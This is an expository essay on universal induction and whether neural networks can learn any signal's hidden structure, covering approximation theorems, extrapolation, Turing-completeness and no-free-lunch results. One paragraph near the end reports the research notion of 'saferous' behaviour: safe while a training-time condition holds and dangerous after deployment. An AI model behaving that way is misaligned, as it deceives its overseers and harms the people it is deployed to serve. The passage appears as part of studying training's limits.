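# Universal induction and the claim that neural networks can model the hidden structure of any signal

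## What the claim says and what is needed to judge it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train one by changing its weights a little at a time until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Networks trained this way now write prose, recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and predict the shapes of proteins, and some researchers conclude that they are general learners, able to find the structure behind any signal. A signal here is any data that can be written as a sequence of symbols, such as text, pixels, audio samples or DNA bases. Its latent structure is the unobserved variables and rules that generate it, such as the grammar behind a sentence or the weather behind a series of barometer readings.

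The idea of a learner that can model any signal is older than today's neural networks. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an idealised predictor, now known as Solomonoff induction, that averages over all computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. No machine can run it, but it gave the idea a mathematical theory, called universal induction. People who make large claims for neural networks often rely on that theory.

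### Versions of the claim

The weakest version of the claim describes what has happened so far. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on the psychological tradition that traces learning to one or two basic mechanisms, observes that engineers use the same rule, gradient-based training of deep networks, for vision, language and game play. Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, made a similar case for the brain. He hypothesizes that the genome supplies the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and that experience supplies the rest. His evidence includes a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That tissue developed features typical of visual cortex and came to work as visual cortex, though less well than normal.

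Success on the signals people have tried doesn't show how well the method would work on others. The middle version of the claim is that, given enough data and computation, a network can learn any distribution, meaning it can match the probabilities with which any source produces its outputs. The strongest version adds that the network finds the rules behind those outputs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, combined the two versions in one sentence of his essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024). The Decoder's article *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* quotes him as saying that humanity had discovered an algorithm that "could really, truly learn any distribution of data", or really, he added in brackets, the underlying "rules" that produce it.

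Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, limits the strong version to nature and adds that the learning must be efficient. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he conjectured that any pattern found in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm". His main example was AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It supports the conjecture only in part, because his slides describe a hybrid system with evolutionary and physical constraints built into its architecture, and biologists had spent decades determining the roughly 170,000 structures available for training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more tentative about hidden rules. It suggests that if the internal structure of trained networks mainly reflects the structure of their data, people who study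 the networks may be studying the process that generated the data.

The disagreement predates the current systems. McAllester's lecture slides *Architectures and Universality* (2017) set the linguist Noam Chomsky against Leonid Levin, Andrey Kolmogorov, Geoffrey Hinton and Jürgen Schmidhuber. In McAllester's paraphrase, Chomsky holds that nobody could learn the grammar of a language without an innate capacity for it, and that learning in any domain needs a strong prior bias. The others hold that universal learning algorithms exist and need no innate knowledge of the domain.

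One recent denial, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues from finite resources. Even if a brain were roughly equivalent to a general computer, the paper argues, it could handle only a sliver of possible problems because its memory, time and attention are limited. The paper adds that a learner that spread a fixed supply of energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. The argument about energy holds only if the tasks have little in common. If a skill acquired for one task also works for many others, the learner does not need a separate share of energy to learn each one.

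One member of that group, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, had argued the point in public with Hassabis in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers, explained below), able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He repeated the concession in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, where he said that nobody can get round the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learner beats chance when averaged equally over all possible target functions. The two men can both be right, because Hassabis is describing what is possible with unlimited resources and LeCun is describing what is possible with real ones.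 On the same dispute, *The Structure Gap* (2026) says that a learner that has to infer a known law from examples needs extra data and parameters, and extrapolates less well.

### Symbols, log loss and compression

To train a network on a signal, an engineer first turns the signal into a sequence of symbols from a fixed list. Text already has this form, and so does DNA, with its four bases. For an image, a program can read the pixels row by row and round each to one of a limited number of brightness or colour levels. *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes a 2023 talk in which Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described such an experiment. In 2020 his colleagues flattened images into pixel sequences and trained a Transformer, the network design behind language models, to predict the next pixel. For sound, a microphone produces a continuously varying voltage,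 and a converter measures it at regular intervals and rounds each measurement. Standard digital telephony takes 8,000 measurements a second and uses 256 levels.

The network reads the symbols so far and outputs a probability for each possible next one. If it gave probability *p* to the symbol that then occurred, its log loss is −log₂ *p*. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/4 costs 2 bits, and 0.99 costs about 0.014. The loss on a whole sequence is the sum

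L = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the symbol at position *t*. During training a computer works out how this sum would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, using a fresh batch of examples each time. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Log loss suits the purpose because its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so a network gains nothing by overstating its confidence.

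The same sum also gives the size of a compressed file. If a sender and a receiver both have the predictor, the sender can divide the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the predicted probabilities, keep the piece belonging to the symbol that occurred, and divide that piece again for the next symbol. The final interval's width is the product of the probabilities given to the symbols that occurred, and a binary fraction that identifies the interval takes at most about two bits more than L. The receiver can make the same predictions, retrace the divisions and recover the sequence. Conversely, a compressor that uses ℓ bits for a string implicitly gives it a probability of about 2^−ℓ. Lecture slides from Tsinghua University trace the connection to Claude Shannon, who in 1951 had people guess the next letter of English text to estimate how far anyone could compress it. A receiver who lacks the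 predictor needs a copy of it, so the full file size for a network includes its weights.

### Two hidden coins

A small example shows what latent structure contributes to prediction. Someone tosses one of two coins out of sight and announces the result as 1 or 0. The first coin gives 1 with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.1. After each toss, the person switches coins with probability 0.1. In the long run half the results are 1s, so an observer who only counts them will give 1 a probability of 0.5 every time, which is a log loss of 1 bit per toss.

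An observer who knows the set-up can do better with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If the observer starts from even odds and sees a 1, the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first coin and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the second, so the probability that the tosser used the first coin rises to 0.9. The tosser may then switch coins, so the probability that the next toss uses the first coin is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability that the next result is a 1 is therefore 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

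If it is a 1, the observer uses 0.40 bits, and if it is a 0, 2.04 bits. The average is 0.80 bits, a fifth less than the counter uses. After a second 1 the prediction rises to 0.805, but it never passes 0.812, however long the run of 1s, because a switch is always possible. The observer only has to remember one number between tosses, *b*, the probability that the first coin is now in use. The probability that the next toss is a 1 is 0.1 + 0.8*b*.

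Unlike this observer, who knew the rules in advance, a learner has to work them out. Suppose it has seen 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Both the two-coin rule and the rule "blocks of three, alternating" are consistent with these results, but the first makes another 0 likely, with probability about 0.8, whereas the second makes a 1 certain. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to favour one generalisation over another that fits the same data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, stress that every learner needs one, because logic alone puts no constraint on unseen data.

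A network can also learn from its input after training has ended, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a language model given a few invented words with their translations may translate another that follows the same pattern. A network trained on sequences from many different pairs of coins could likewise use the tosses in its input to estimate how biased the current coins are and how often the tosser switches between them. Ebtekar and colleagues cite work arguing that in-context learning resembles Bayesian inference.

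### Programs and their lengths

In the stronger versions, "any" usually means anything a computer program could produce. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine produce it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, since a one-line program prints them. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. The two-coin sequence falls in between, because a short program can state the rules but still needs more than 0.6 million bits to record how a million tosses fell.

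The choice of machine has a limited effect on program length. McAllester explains that a program written for one universal language will run in another once a compiler is added, so the two lengths differ by at most the size of that compiler. This difference is small for long data but can outweigh everything else when the data is short.

Sutskever built his account of learning on these ideas. If two files, such as a mass of unlabelled text and a smaller set of labelled examples, are compressed together, a good compressor will use patterns in the first to shorten the second. The saving over compressing them separately measures what the files share. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program for the data, which no algorithm can do in general. In his talk, Sutskever described a large network as a small computer with limited memory and a limited number of steps, and SGD as a search over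 the programs it could run. Bigger networks would then come closer to the ideal. He said this view holds "if you squint hard enough", and he proved nothing about how close any real network comes.

### Six premises

The path from "a program could have produced this signal" to "a network will find its hidden structure" takes six premises.

1. The signal has structure that a program could describe.
2. A network can represent that structure.
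3. The network prefers it to rival functions that fit the same data.
4. Training finds it at a feasible cost.
5. The data suffice, and new data resemble them.
6. Good prediction means that the network has captured the hidden structure.

A network can learn any distribution only if the first five conditions hold, and it can find the rules only if the sixth holds too. Each condition can fail separately. A fair coin has no pattern from toss to toss, so no predictor of any size can average a loss below 1 bit per toss.

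Defenders of the claim most often cite neural networks' ability to represent functions. The universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region, but this gives the claim only limited support. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that histograms have an equivalent property, and *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues that the real difficulty is whether a network can learn the answer from the available data.

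A preference for short descriptions would help a great deal, as a theorem in McAllester's slides makes precise. Suppose a program of |h| bits has an average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, of ℓ̂ on N training examples. In one of the theorem's forms, with probability at least 1 − δ its expected loss on new examples from the same source is at most

2 × [ ℓ̂ + (0.69 |h| + ln(1/δ)) / N ].

A program of 10,000 bits that fits a million examples perfectly will therefore have an expected loss below 0.014, with 99 per cent confidence. The theorem applies to networks only to the extent that training leads them to functions with short descriptions, and McAllester adds that it gives no method for finding the short program. Levin devised a search that runs all programs side by side and gives a program of |h| bits a fraction 2^−|h| of the running time. It will find any solution it can check, but for a program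 of 100 bits it takes about 10³⁰ times as long as running the program itself.

Hassabis uses the word "efficiently" to claim that learners avoid this difficulty in nature. In his conversation with Manyika, he reasons that most natural things, from cells to planetary orbits, have structures that have stayed stable over time, and that such structures should follow some learnable pattern. He presents this as a hunch, and he suspects that some problems will remain impractical to solve.

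The requirement that new data resemble the old is easy to break. If the person with the coins starts switching half the time, the sequence becomes indistinguishable from fair tosses. An observer who still gives 1 a probability of 0.756 after every 1 and 0.244 after every 0 then has an average loss of 1.22 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the sequence and always predicts 0.5.

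There is less agreement about the sixth premise than about the others. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) rejects it, arguing that people who credit deep networks with extracting knowledge from data confuse predictive performance with reasoning. The coin example gives that objection some support. A table with the correct probability for each of the million or so possible histories of 20 tosses would predict the next toss exactly as well as an observer who tracks *b*, though nothing in the table corresponds to a coin. A network much smaller than the table cannot store every history, so it may instead learn to track *b* or something like it. Sutskever has cited an example from 2017, which a book chapter from Manning recounts. He and other OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews and found that a single unit inside it tracked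 whether the review was favourable.

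## What neural networks can represent

Training can only find functions that some setting of the weights would produce. To model any signal, a network must therefore be able to represent whatever function predicts it. The best-known results date from around 1990 and concern a network that passes a list of numbers *x* to a single layer of units and adds up their outputs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, to the result.

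Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that such networks have the property now known as universal approximation. His activation function σ is continuous and sigmoidal, which means that σ(t) approaches 1 as t grows and 0 as t falls. Take any continuous function *f* on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε above zero. Then some finite number N of units, with suitable weights, gives a sum

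G(x) = Σ αⱼ σ(yⱼ · x + θⱼ), for j = 1 to N,

that differs from f(x) by less than ε at every point of the cube. Here yⱼ is the list of weights on unit *j*'s inputs, θⱼ is its constant and αⱼ is the weight on its output.

Two years later Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended the result to any closed and bounded region, and to any activation function that is continuous, bounded and not constant. Many modern networks use the ReLU, max(0, z), which is unbounded. Hornik's argument still covers these networks, because the difference between two ReLUs, max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1), is a bounded ramp that a network can use as a unit. The result does not extend to polynomial activation functions. For example, a layer of units that square their totals can produce only quadratic functions, however many units it has.

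Hornik's theorem covers what networks can represent, not how they learn, although he concluded that the layered architecture gives them "the potential of being universal learning machines". Cybenko's proof, which works by contradiction, doesn't cover learning either. If the sums could not approximate some continuous function, there would be a way to spread positive and negative weight over the cube so that every possible unit averaged out to zero. But units approach steps as they get steeper, and no such spread of weight can cancel on every step. Suitable values for α, y and θ must therefore exist, but the proof gives no way to calculate them.

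### Building a function from bumps

The textbook chapter *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function* gives an easy-to-follow construction for functions of one input, using the activation function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A unit that computes σ(1000x − 200) outputs almost 0 when x is below 0.2 and almost 1 when x is above it. Subtracting a second unit that steps up at 0.4 leaves a bump that is almost 1 between 0.2 and 0.4 and almost 0 elsewhere. Output weights of *h* and −*h* give the bump a height of *h*.

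Five such pairs make five bumps that cover the range from 0 to 1. The bumps approximate x² if the height of each is the square of its interval's midpoint: 0.01, 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. The worst error is 0.19, at x = 1. With 100 bumps, made from 200 units, it falls to about 0.01 if the steps are sharp enough. The chapter calls the result a lookup table.

The construction uses both of the theorem's conditions. Because *f* is continuous, it hardly changes within a narrow enough interval, so a single height approximates it closely there. Because the region is bounded, a finite number of intervals covers it. Hornik illustrates why continuity matters with a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Any continuous function misses it by at least a half somewhere near the jump.

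A row of bumps is a histogram, and Cybenko listed other families with similar guarantees, though these limit the average error instead of the largest error. One family consists of sums of rectangular boxes of a single fixed size, moved and rotated. Another consists of sums of shifted and stretched copies of almost any curve with a finite, non-zero area under it, such as the Gaussian bell curve. Since histograms and sums of bell curves can also approximate anything in this sense, the theorem cannot explain why neural networks model images and text so much better than those methods do.

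It also does not show how much data a network needs or whether training will find good weights. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested both on the function x². The output of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight pieces, and each unit in a single layer adds at most one corner. The researchers trained networks with 12 units on between 5 and 150 points. As the number of points increased, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the corners better. In 24 further runs with networks of different widths, training failed to find better weights that existed every time, and the largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times the smallest that any chain with the same number of pieces could achieve.

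### The number of units

The bump construction becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With ten intervals per input, a function of two inputs needs 100 cells and a function of ten inputs needs 10¹⁰. A function that takes a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale picture has 784 inputs, so it would need 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

Sloping pieces fit better than flat ones, but the number needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Rocha and colleagues explain that if a straight line joins two points on a curve a distance *h* apart, the error between them is at most h²/8 times the curve's greatest second derivative. Halving the error therefore takes pieces about 30 per cent shorter in every direction. In *d* dimensions, an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces, which for ε = 0.01 is again ten along each input, or 10^d in total. They cite Dmitry Yarotsky's proofs that the number of units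 a ReLU network needs grows in this way. Cybenko had already guessed that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms".

Some functions escape this growth, and Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, identified a large class of them. Fourier analysis breaks a function into waves of different frequencies and directions. Barron multiplied the strength of each wave by its frequency and added up the results:

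C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

where ω is the frequency and f̂(ω) the strength of the wave at that frequency. C is small for functions that vary gently and large for those with a lot of rapid oscillation. If C is finite, some network with *n* sigmoidal units has a mean squared error of at most

(2rC)² / n

over the inputs within a distance *r* of the origin. The number of dimensions does not appear in the exponent of *n*.

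The proof resembles an opinion poll. A function with finite C is a weighted average of infinitely many simple units, and a random sample of *n* of them estimates it with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A poll's accuracy likewise depends on the number of people asked, and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Barron also proved that methods with fixed building blocks cannot match this. A histogram or a standard polynomial fit uses a fixed list of *n* functions and adjusts only how much of each to add. Whatever the list, some function in Barron's class will leave a squared error of at least the order of n^(−2/d). In ten dimensions, reducing that error tenfold could take 100,000 times as many terms, whereas Barron's bound for networks falls tenfold with ten times as many units. Networks do better because training can also adjust the weights inside each unit, so that the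 unit responds to whichever direction matters for the function being approximated. Barron's result therefore distinguishes networks from histograms, which universal approximation does not do.

How much Barron's result helps depends on C, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, *d*. Barron's examples of well-behaved functions include the bell curve, for which C is at most √*d*, so doubling the inputs at most doubles the number of units that the bound requires. For functions that depend only on a single weighted sum of the inputs, C need not grow at all. But for functions that depend only on the distance from the origin, C is typically exponential in *d*. The result therefore helps only with signals whose structure keeps C from growing too fast. Barron added that nobody knew of an algorithm guaranteed to find the right weights in a reasonable time.

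### Outside the region

Two networks can agree to within ε inside the region the theorem covers and differ widely outside it. A ReLU network's output consists of finitely many linear pieces, so along any straight line away from the data, it eventually stays on a single piece. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that this happens at any depth, and that networks of tanh units, whose curve levels off at −1 and 1, approach a constant. Neither kind can continue a wave indefinitely. When the researchers trained networks on a sine wave between −5 and 5, both kinds fitted the training points, but outside that range the ReLU network continued in a straight line and the tanh network went flat.

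The last linear piece might in principle begin far from the data, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that in practice the output straightens almost immediately outside the training range. There, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in their networks' predictions along any direction from the origin. They proved a version of this for an idealised two-layer network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitesimally small steps. Their networks failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but extended linear functions correctly as long as the training examples surrounded the origin.

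*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) gives an example of ground that sinks slowly under a load. Networks trained on the first two years matched the measurements to within about 3 millimetres. For year ten, however, the ReLU network predicted about 290 millimetres of settlement, 190 millimetres too much, while the tanh and sigmoid networks levelled off too early.

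Many current networks use smoother activation functions, such as the GELU, to which the ReLU theorem of Xu and colleagues does not automatically apply. Rocha and colleagues found that their GELU network's output diverged in both directions, even though the GELU itself is close to a straight line on one side and close to zero on the other. In other networks, according to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), predictions often approach a constant as inputs move further from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input, so it is cautious but does not reflect the rule behind the data.

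Researchers can fix a particular failure by building the missing pattern into the network. Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation function called Snake, x + sin²(ax)/a, which rises steadily with a ripple on top. They proved that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any continuous periodic function along the entire number line, and their own network continued the sine wave at the right frequency. But in the experiments of *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), training often pushed the frequency of Snake networks as high as it would go and again missed the settings that would have fitted the wave.

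Xu and colleagues had more success with graph neural networks, which apply the same small network to every point of a graph and combine the results from neighbouring points. These can find shortest paths in graphs larger than any in training if the architecture suits the task. Finding a shortest path alternates between adding distances and picking the smallest total. The network would not extend the second operation correctly by itself, but if the designer builds it in, the network only has to learn the first, which is linear and therefore extends correctly.

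Older statistical methods show the same dependence. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) reports that how well a method extrapolates depends on its inductive bias, not on how well it fits the data within the training range.

### From functions to programs

The theorems above concern functions with a fixed number of inputs. But a signal can be any length, and the stronger versions of the claim are about programs. The corresponding property is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out the steps of any Turing machine. Neural networks are Turing-complete only under assumptions about precision, memory and the number of steps.

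A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a fixed set of numbers, its state, after each symbol. A single number can hold a stack of bits as the digits of a binary fraction. The network adds a bit to the top of the stack by halving the number and adding half the bit, and removes it by doubling the number and dropping the part before the point. Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape, with one holding the symbols to the left of the machine's reading head and the other holding those to the right. Moving the head shifts a bit from one stack to the other.

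This works only if the numbers have unlimited precision, because a tape with a million symbols needs a million digits. Real hardware typically stores each number in 32 bits or fewer. A recurrent network with *k* such numbers has at most 2^(32k) states, so it is a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed amount of memory. The number of states is enormous even for a small network, but the network still can't perform computations that need unlimited memory.

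Transformers can get round the limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and reading them back. A transformer performs a fixed number of rounds of calculation for each symbol it produces, so by writing more symbols it can go through as many rounds as it needs, and it can use the text as memory. Earlier proofs that such transformers are Turing-complete suggested that the context window, the stretch of text that the transformer can read at once, had to grow with the running time of the computation. Li and Wang's *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that the window has to grow only with the amount of tape the computation uses. Their transformer has a fixed number of weights with a fixed number of bits in each, whatever the length of the input. A program that runs for a million steps on 1,000 cells of tape would need a window of 1,000 symbols,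 give or take a constant factor.

Their construction treats the window as a queue. New symbols join at one end, the oldest drop out at the other, and the tape's contents circulate. But a single step of the Turing machine can require a full circuit of the tape, which in this example would bring the total to about a billion written symbols. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the number of symbols written per step from *s*, the length of tape in use, to *s* raised to a power *c*. A transformer with enough layers and attention heads (the parts that draw on earlier text) can make *c* as small as desired. If *c* is 0.1, the billion symbols become about two million, again ignoring constant factors.

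*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs a single fixed transformer that can compute any computable function when the prompt contains a suitable description of that function. The construction uses a simplified form of attention instead of the softmax function that real transformers use, a gap that *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) addresses. What a transformer can compute still depends on how many steps it writes. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer that writes only about log *n* steps for an input of length *n* cannot solve some ordinary problems, such as deciding whether a system of one-way streets has a route between two places.

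*Ask, and it shall be given* also acknowledges that practical transformers have bounded context windows, and that the existence of a transformer that can simulate any program does not imply that a transformer will learn to do so. Like Cybenko's theorem, a proof of Turing-completeness shows only that suitable weights exist. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network has them.

### Longer inputs than in training

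A natural way to test whether a network has learned a rule is to train it on short sequences and try it on longer ones, where the right rule still works but a memorised table of cases does not. How hard this is depends partly on the memory the rule needs. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks sets of strings by the kind of memory needed to recognise them. Deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s needs a single bit of memory at any length. Checking that several kinds of bracket match up needs a stack, and checking that the second half of a string repeats the first needs something closer to a tape.

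Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used this ranking in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), a study of 20,910 trained models. Rocha and colleagues report that a network's architecture predicted whether it would generalise beyond its training distribution. In some cases no amount of data or training time led to "any non-trivial generalization", even though the models had sufficient capacity.

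Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, gave a transformer two short sequences of digits, each repeating with its own period, and had it add them position by position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For instance, 1, 2, 3 repeated and 1, 2 repeated give 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. The training examples had periods from 4 to 14 but excluded every pair in which both periods were between 8 and 11. A three-layer model scored 94.7 per cent on pairs of periods from training, 29.8 per cent on the excluded pairs and 22.6 per cent when a period lay outside the training range. With seven layers, the last two scores rose to 57.2 and 32.7 per cent. More closely spaced training periods also improved the score on the excluded pairs, but left the score outside the range almost unchanged.

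The model had not learned a procedure that works for any period, though the task needs only repetition and addition. The networks were small, and Liu and colleagues did not let them write out intermediate steps. The proofs of Turing-completeness depend on that ability, so the results do not show how a large model with a chain of thought would perform.

Rocha and colleagues argue from failures of this kind that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A model that merely fits the data has small errors, which grow outside the data and build up when one step feeds into the next. This explains the straight-line failures well, but the requirement is too strict as a general rule.

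The two hidden coins provide a counterexample. To predict the tosses, a network only has to update *b*, the probability that the first coin is in use. However long the sequence, *b* stays between 0.1 and 0.9. The update is therefore a continuous function on a bounded region, and the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a small network can perform it to any desired accuracy. Measured in log-odds, ln(b/(1 − b)), an existing error shrinks by at least a fifth with each toss, because the chance of a switch pulls every estimate back towards even odds. The accumulated error therefore never exceeds five times the largest error made at a single toss. A network trained on a hundred tosses could follow the coins for a million, even if it had learned the update only approximately.

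Brackets are harder, even when there is only one kind. The network has to count how many are open, and a long enough input can take that count past any value that occurred in training. An error of one gives the wrong answer, and later brackets won't correct it.

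## Why data alone cannot justify a prediction

A network that can represent the right rule can also represent a vast number of wrong ones that fit the same examples. The no-free-lunch theorems show that the examples alone give no reason to prefer one of these rules over another. Wolpert and Schaffer published the best-known versions in the 1990s, and Ebtekar and colleagues give a finite version that needs only counting.

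### The proof

A function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and a learner that has seen its values at m inputs has to predict its value at another. Each of the n − m unseen inputs could have any of the k values, so k^(n−m) functions fit the examples. Fixing the value at the input being predicted leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of those functions give it each possible value. Any prediction is therefore right for exactly one in k of the functions that fit. A cleverer method would not help, because all of these functions would have produced the same examples.

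If every function counts equally, all learners do as well on unseen inputs as a random guess. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, leaves out the inputs already seen because a learner could score well on those just by reproducing its training set. Leaving them out usually makes little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, consider examples with 40 yes-or-no features, where every combination is equally likely. With fewer than a million training examples, counting the seen inputs changes the expected error rate by less than about one in a million.

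They also show how the theorem works for sequences. Suppose someone predicts, on three mornings in a row, whether breakfast will taste good. There are eight possible histories. Any fixed rule for predicting from the previous mornings makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. A rule that expects the past to continue therefore has the same overall record as a rule that expects the opposite.

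### Lines and cubics

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which a function f takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Arithmetic is modulo 19, so it wraps round like the hours on a clock, and 18 + 1 = 0. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). The data fit 19¹⁶ functions, or about 288 quintillion. These split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0), with 19¹⁵, or about 15 quintillion, for each.

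Most people would guess that f(x) = x and predict 0. But the cubic

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19)

fits as well, because the product is zero at all three inputs, and its value at 0 is 9. Multiplying the product by any other number from 0 to 18 gives another function that fits, and the 19 functions of this kind predict 19 different values at 0. Knowing that the answer is a polynomial of degree three or less would therefore not narrow down f(0) at all.

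Under statistical learning theory, a smaller hypothesis class (the set of candidate functions) is preferable. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but only 361 straight lines. If the three values had been random, the probability that some line fitted them would have been 1 in 19, whereas some cubic always fits. If there were no pattern, a fit would therefore be surprising only within the class of lines.

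However, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which include the cubic above, also make up a class of 361. The probability that some member fits random values is again 1 in 19. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that this class looks like cheating, since they built it after seeing the data, but they ask what, apart from intuition, makes the class of lines any less tailored. If the true function is f(x) = x, no member of the cubic class agrees with it at more than three of the 19 inputs, and the same limit applies to lines if the true function is the cubic above. Learning theory supports using a small class but does not specify which one.

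Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe general rule either. The function that equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and equals 10 for larger inputs is easy to describe, but no polynomial of degree below 10 matches it.

Testing on further examples does not solve the problem either. Suppose a learner picks at random from the functions that fit, checks its choice on some held-out inputs, and repeats this until a function passes. That function fits more of the data, but its values at the unchecked inputs are as random as before. Similarly, a learner that starts with equal probabilities for all the functions and updates them by Bayes' rule still gives each possible value at 0 a probability of 1/19 after the three examples.

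The ambiguity also affects attempts to train AI systems to behave safely. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a condition that holds throughout training but not once the system is in use. They coin the word "saferous" for behaviour that is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training is also saferous, so nobody can tell from the training data whether the system has learned safe or saferous behaviour.

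### Learning from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple functions does not justify choosing the straight line. They apply the counting proof to series of learning problems. There are 19¹⁹ functions from the 19 inputs to the 19 values, about 2 × 10²⁴, and each can be given its own number. A series of learning problems is then itself a function, from a problem's place in the series to the number of its solution. Among all the series in which the first thousand solutions are f(x) = x, each of the 19¹⁹ functions is the solution to the next problem equally often.

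Their toy model of evolution illustrates the same point. In an infinite population, each creature computes some fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day they all receive one input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. If all functions are equally common at the start, one creature in 6,859 is left after inputs of 4, 8 and 11. These survivors have a perfect record, but on the fourth day only one in 19 of them survives, the same rate as on the first.

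An uneven starting population changes the outcome. Suppose one creature in a thousand computes f(x) = x, with all functions equally common among the rest. After three days, these creatures make up 87 per cent of the population, and 88 per cent of all creatures survive the fourth day. If the one in a thousand had computed the cubic instead, they would also have made up 87 per cent after three days, but the fourth day's input of 0 would have killed them all, leaving less than 1 per cent of the population alive. The initial bias has to suit the environment, and nobody can tell from the first three days whether it does.

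Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules in nature readily form simple computing machines, so functions with simple circuits were more common from the start. Evolution could build on this bias but could not have acquired it from nothing.

David Hume made the general argument in the eighteenth century. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconstruct it, logic cannot show that observed patterns will continue, because they could stop without contradiction. Experience cannot show it either, because appealing to past success already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Experience can support one inductive bias only by relying on another, so it cannot ultimately justify all of them.

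### The reply from real data

Critics object that the theorem gives every possible function equal weight. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that the world is instead "massively structured". They cite Solomonoff induction, which favors short programs, as evidence that a learner can exploit structure without knowing in advance what kind it will be.

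Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) develop this reply with a theorem and experiments in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They point out that if all sequences are weighted equally, the chance of another 1 after a million 1s is still a half. In their view, one kind of learner can work in many domains because real data have low Kolmogorov complexity and neural networks are biased towards low complexity too.

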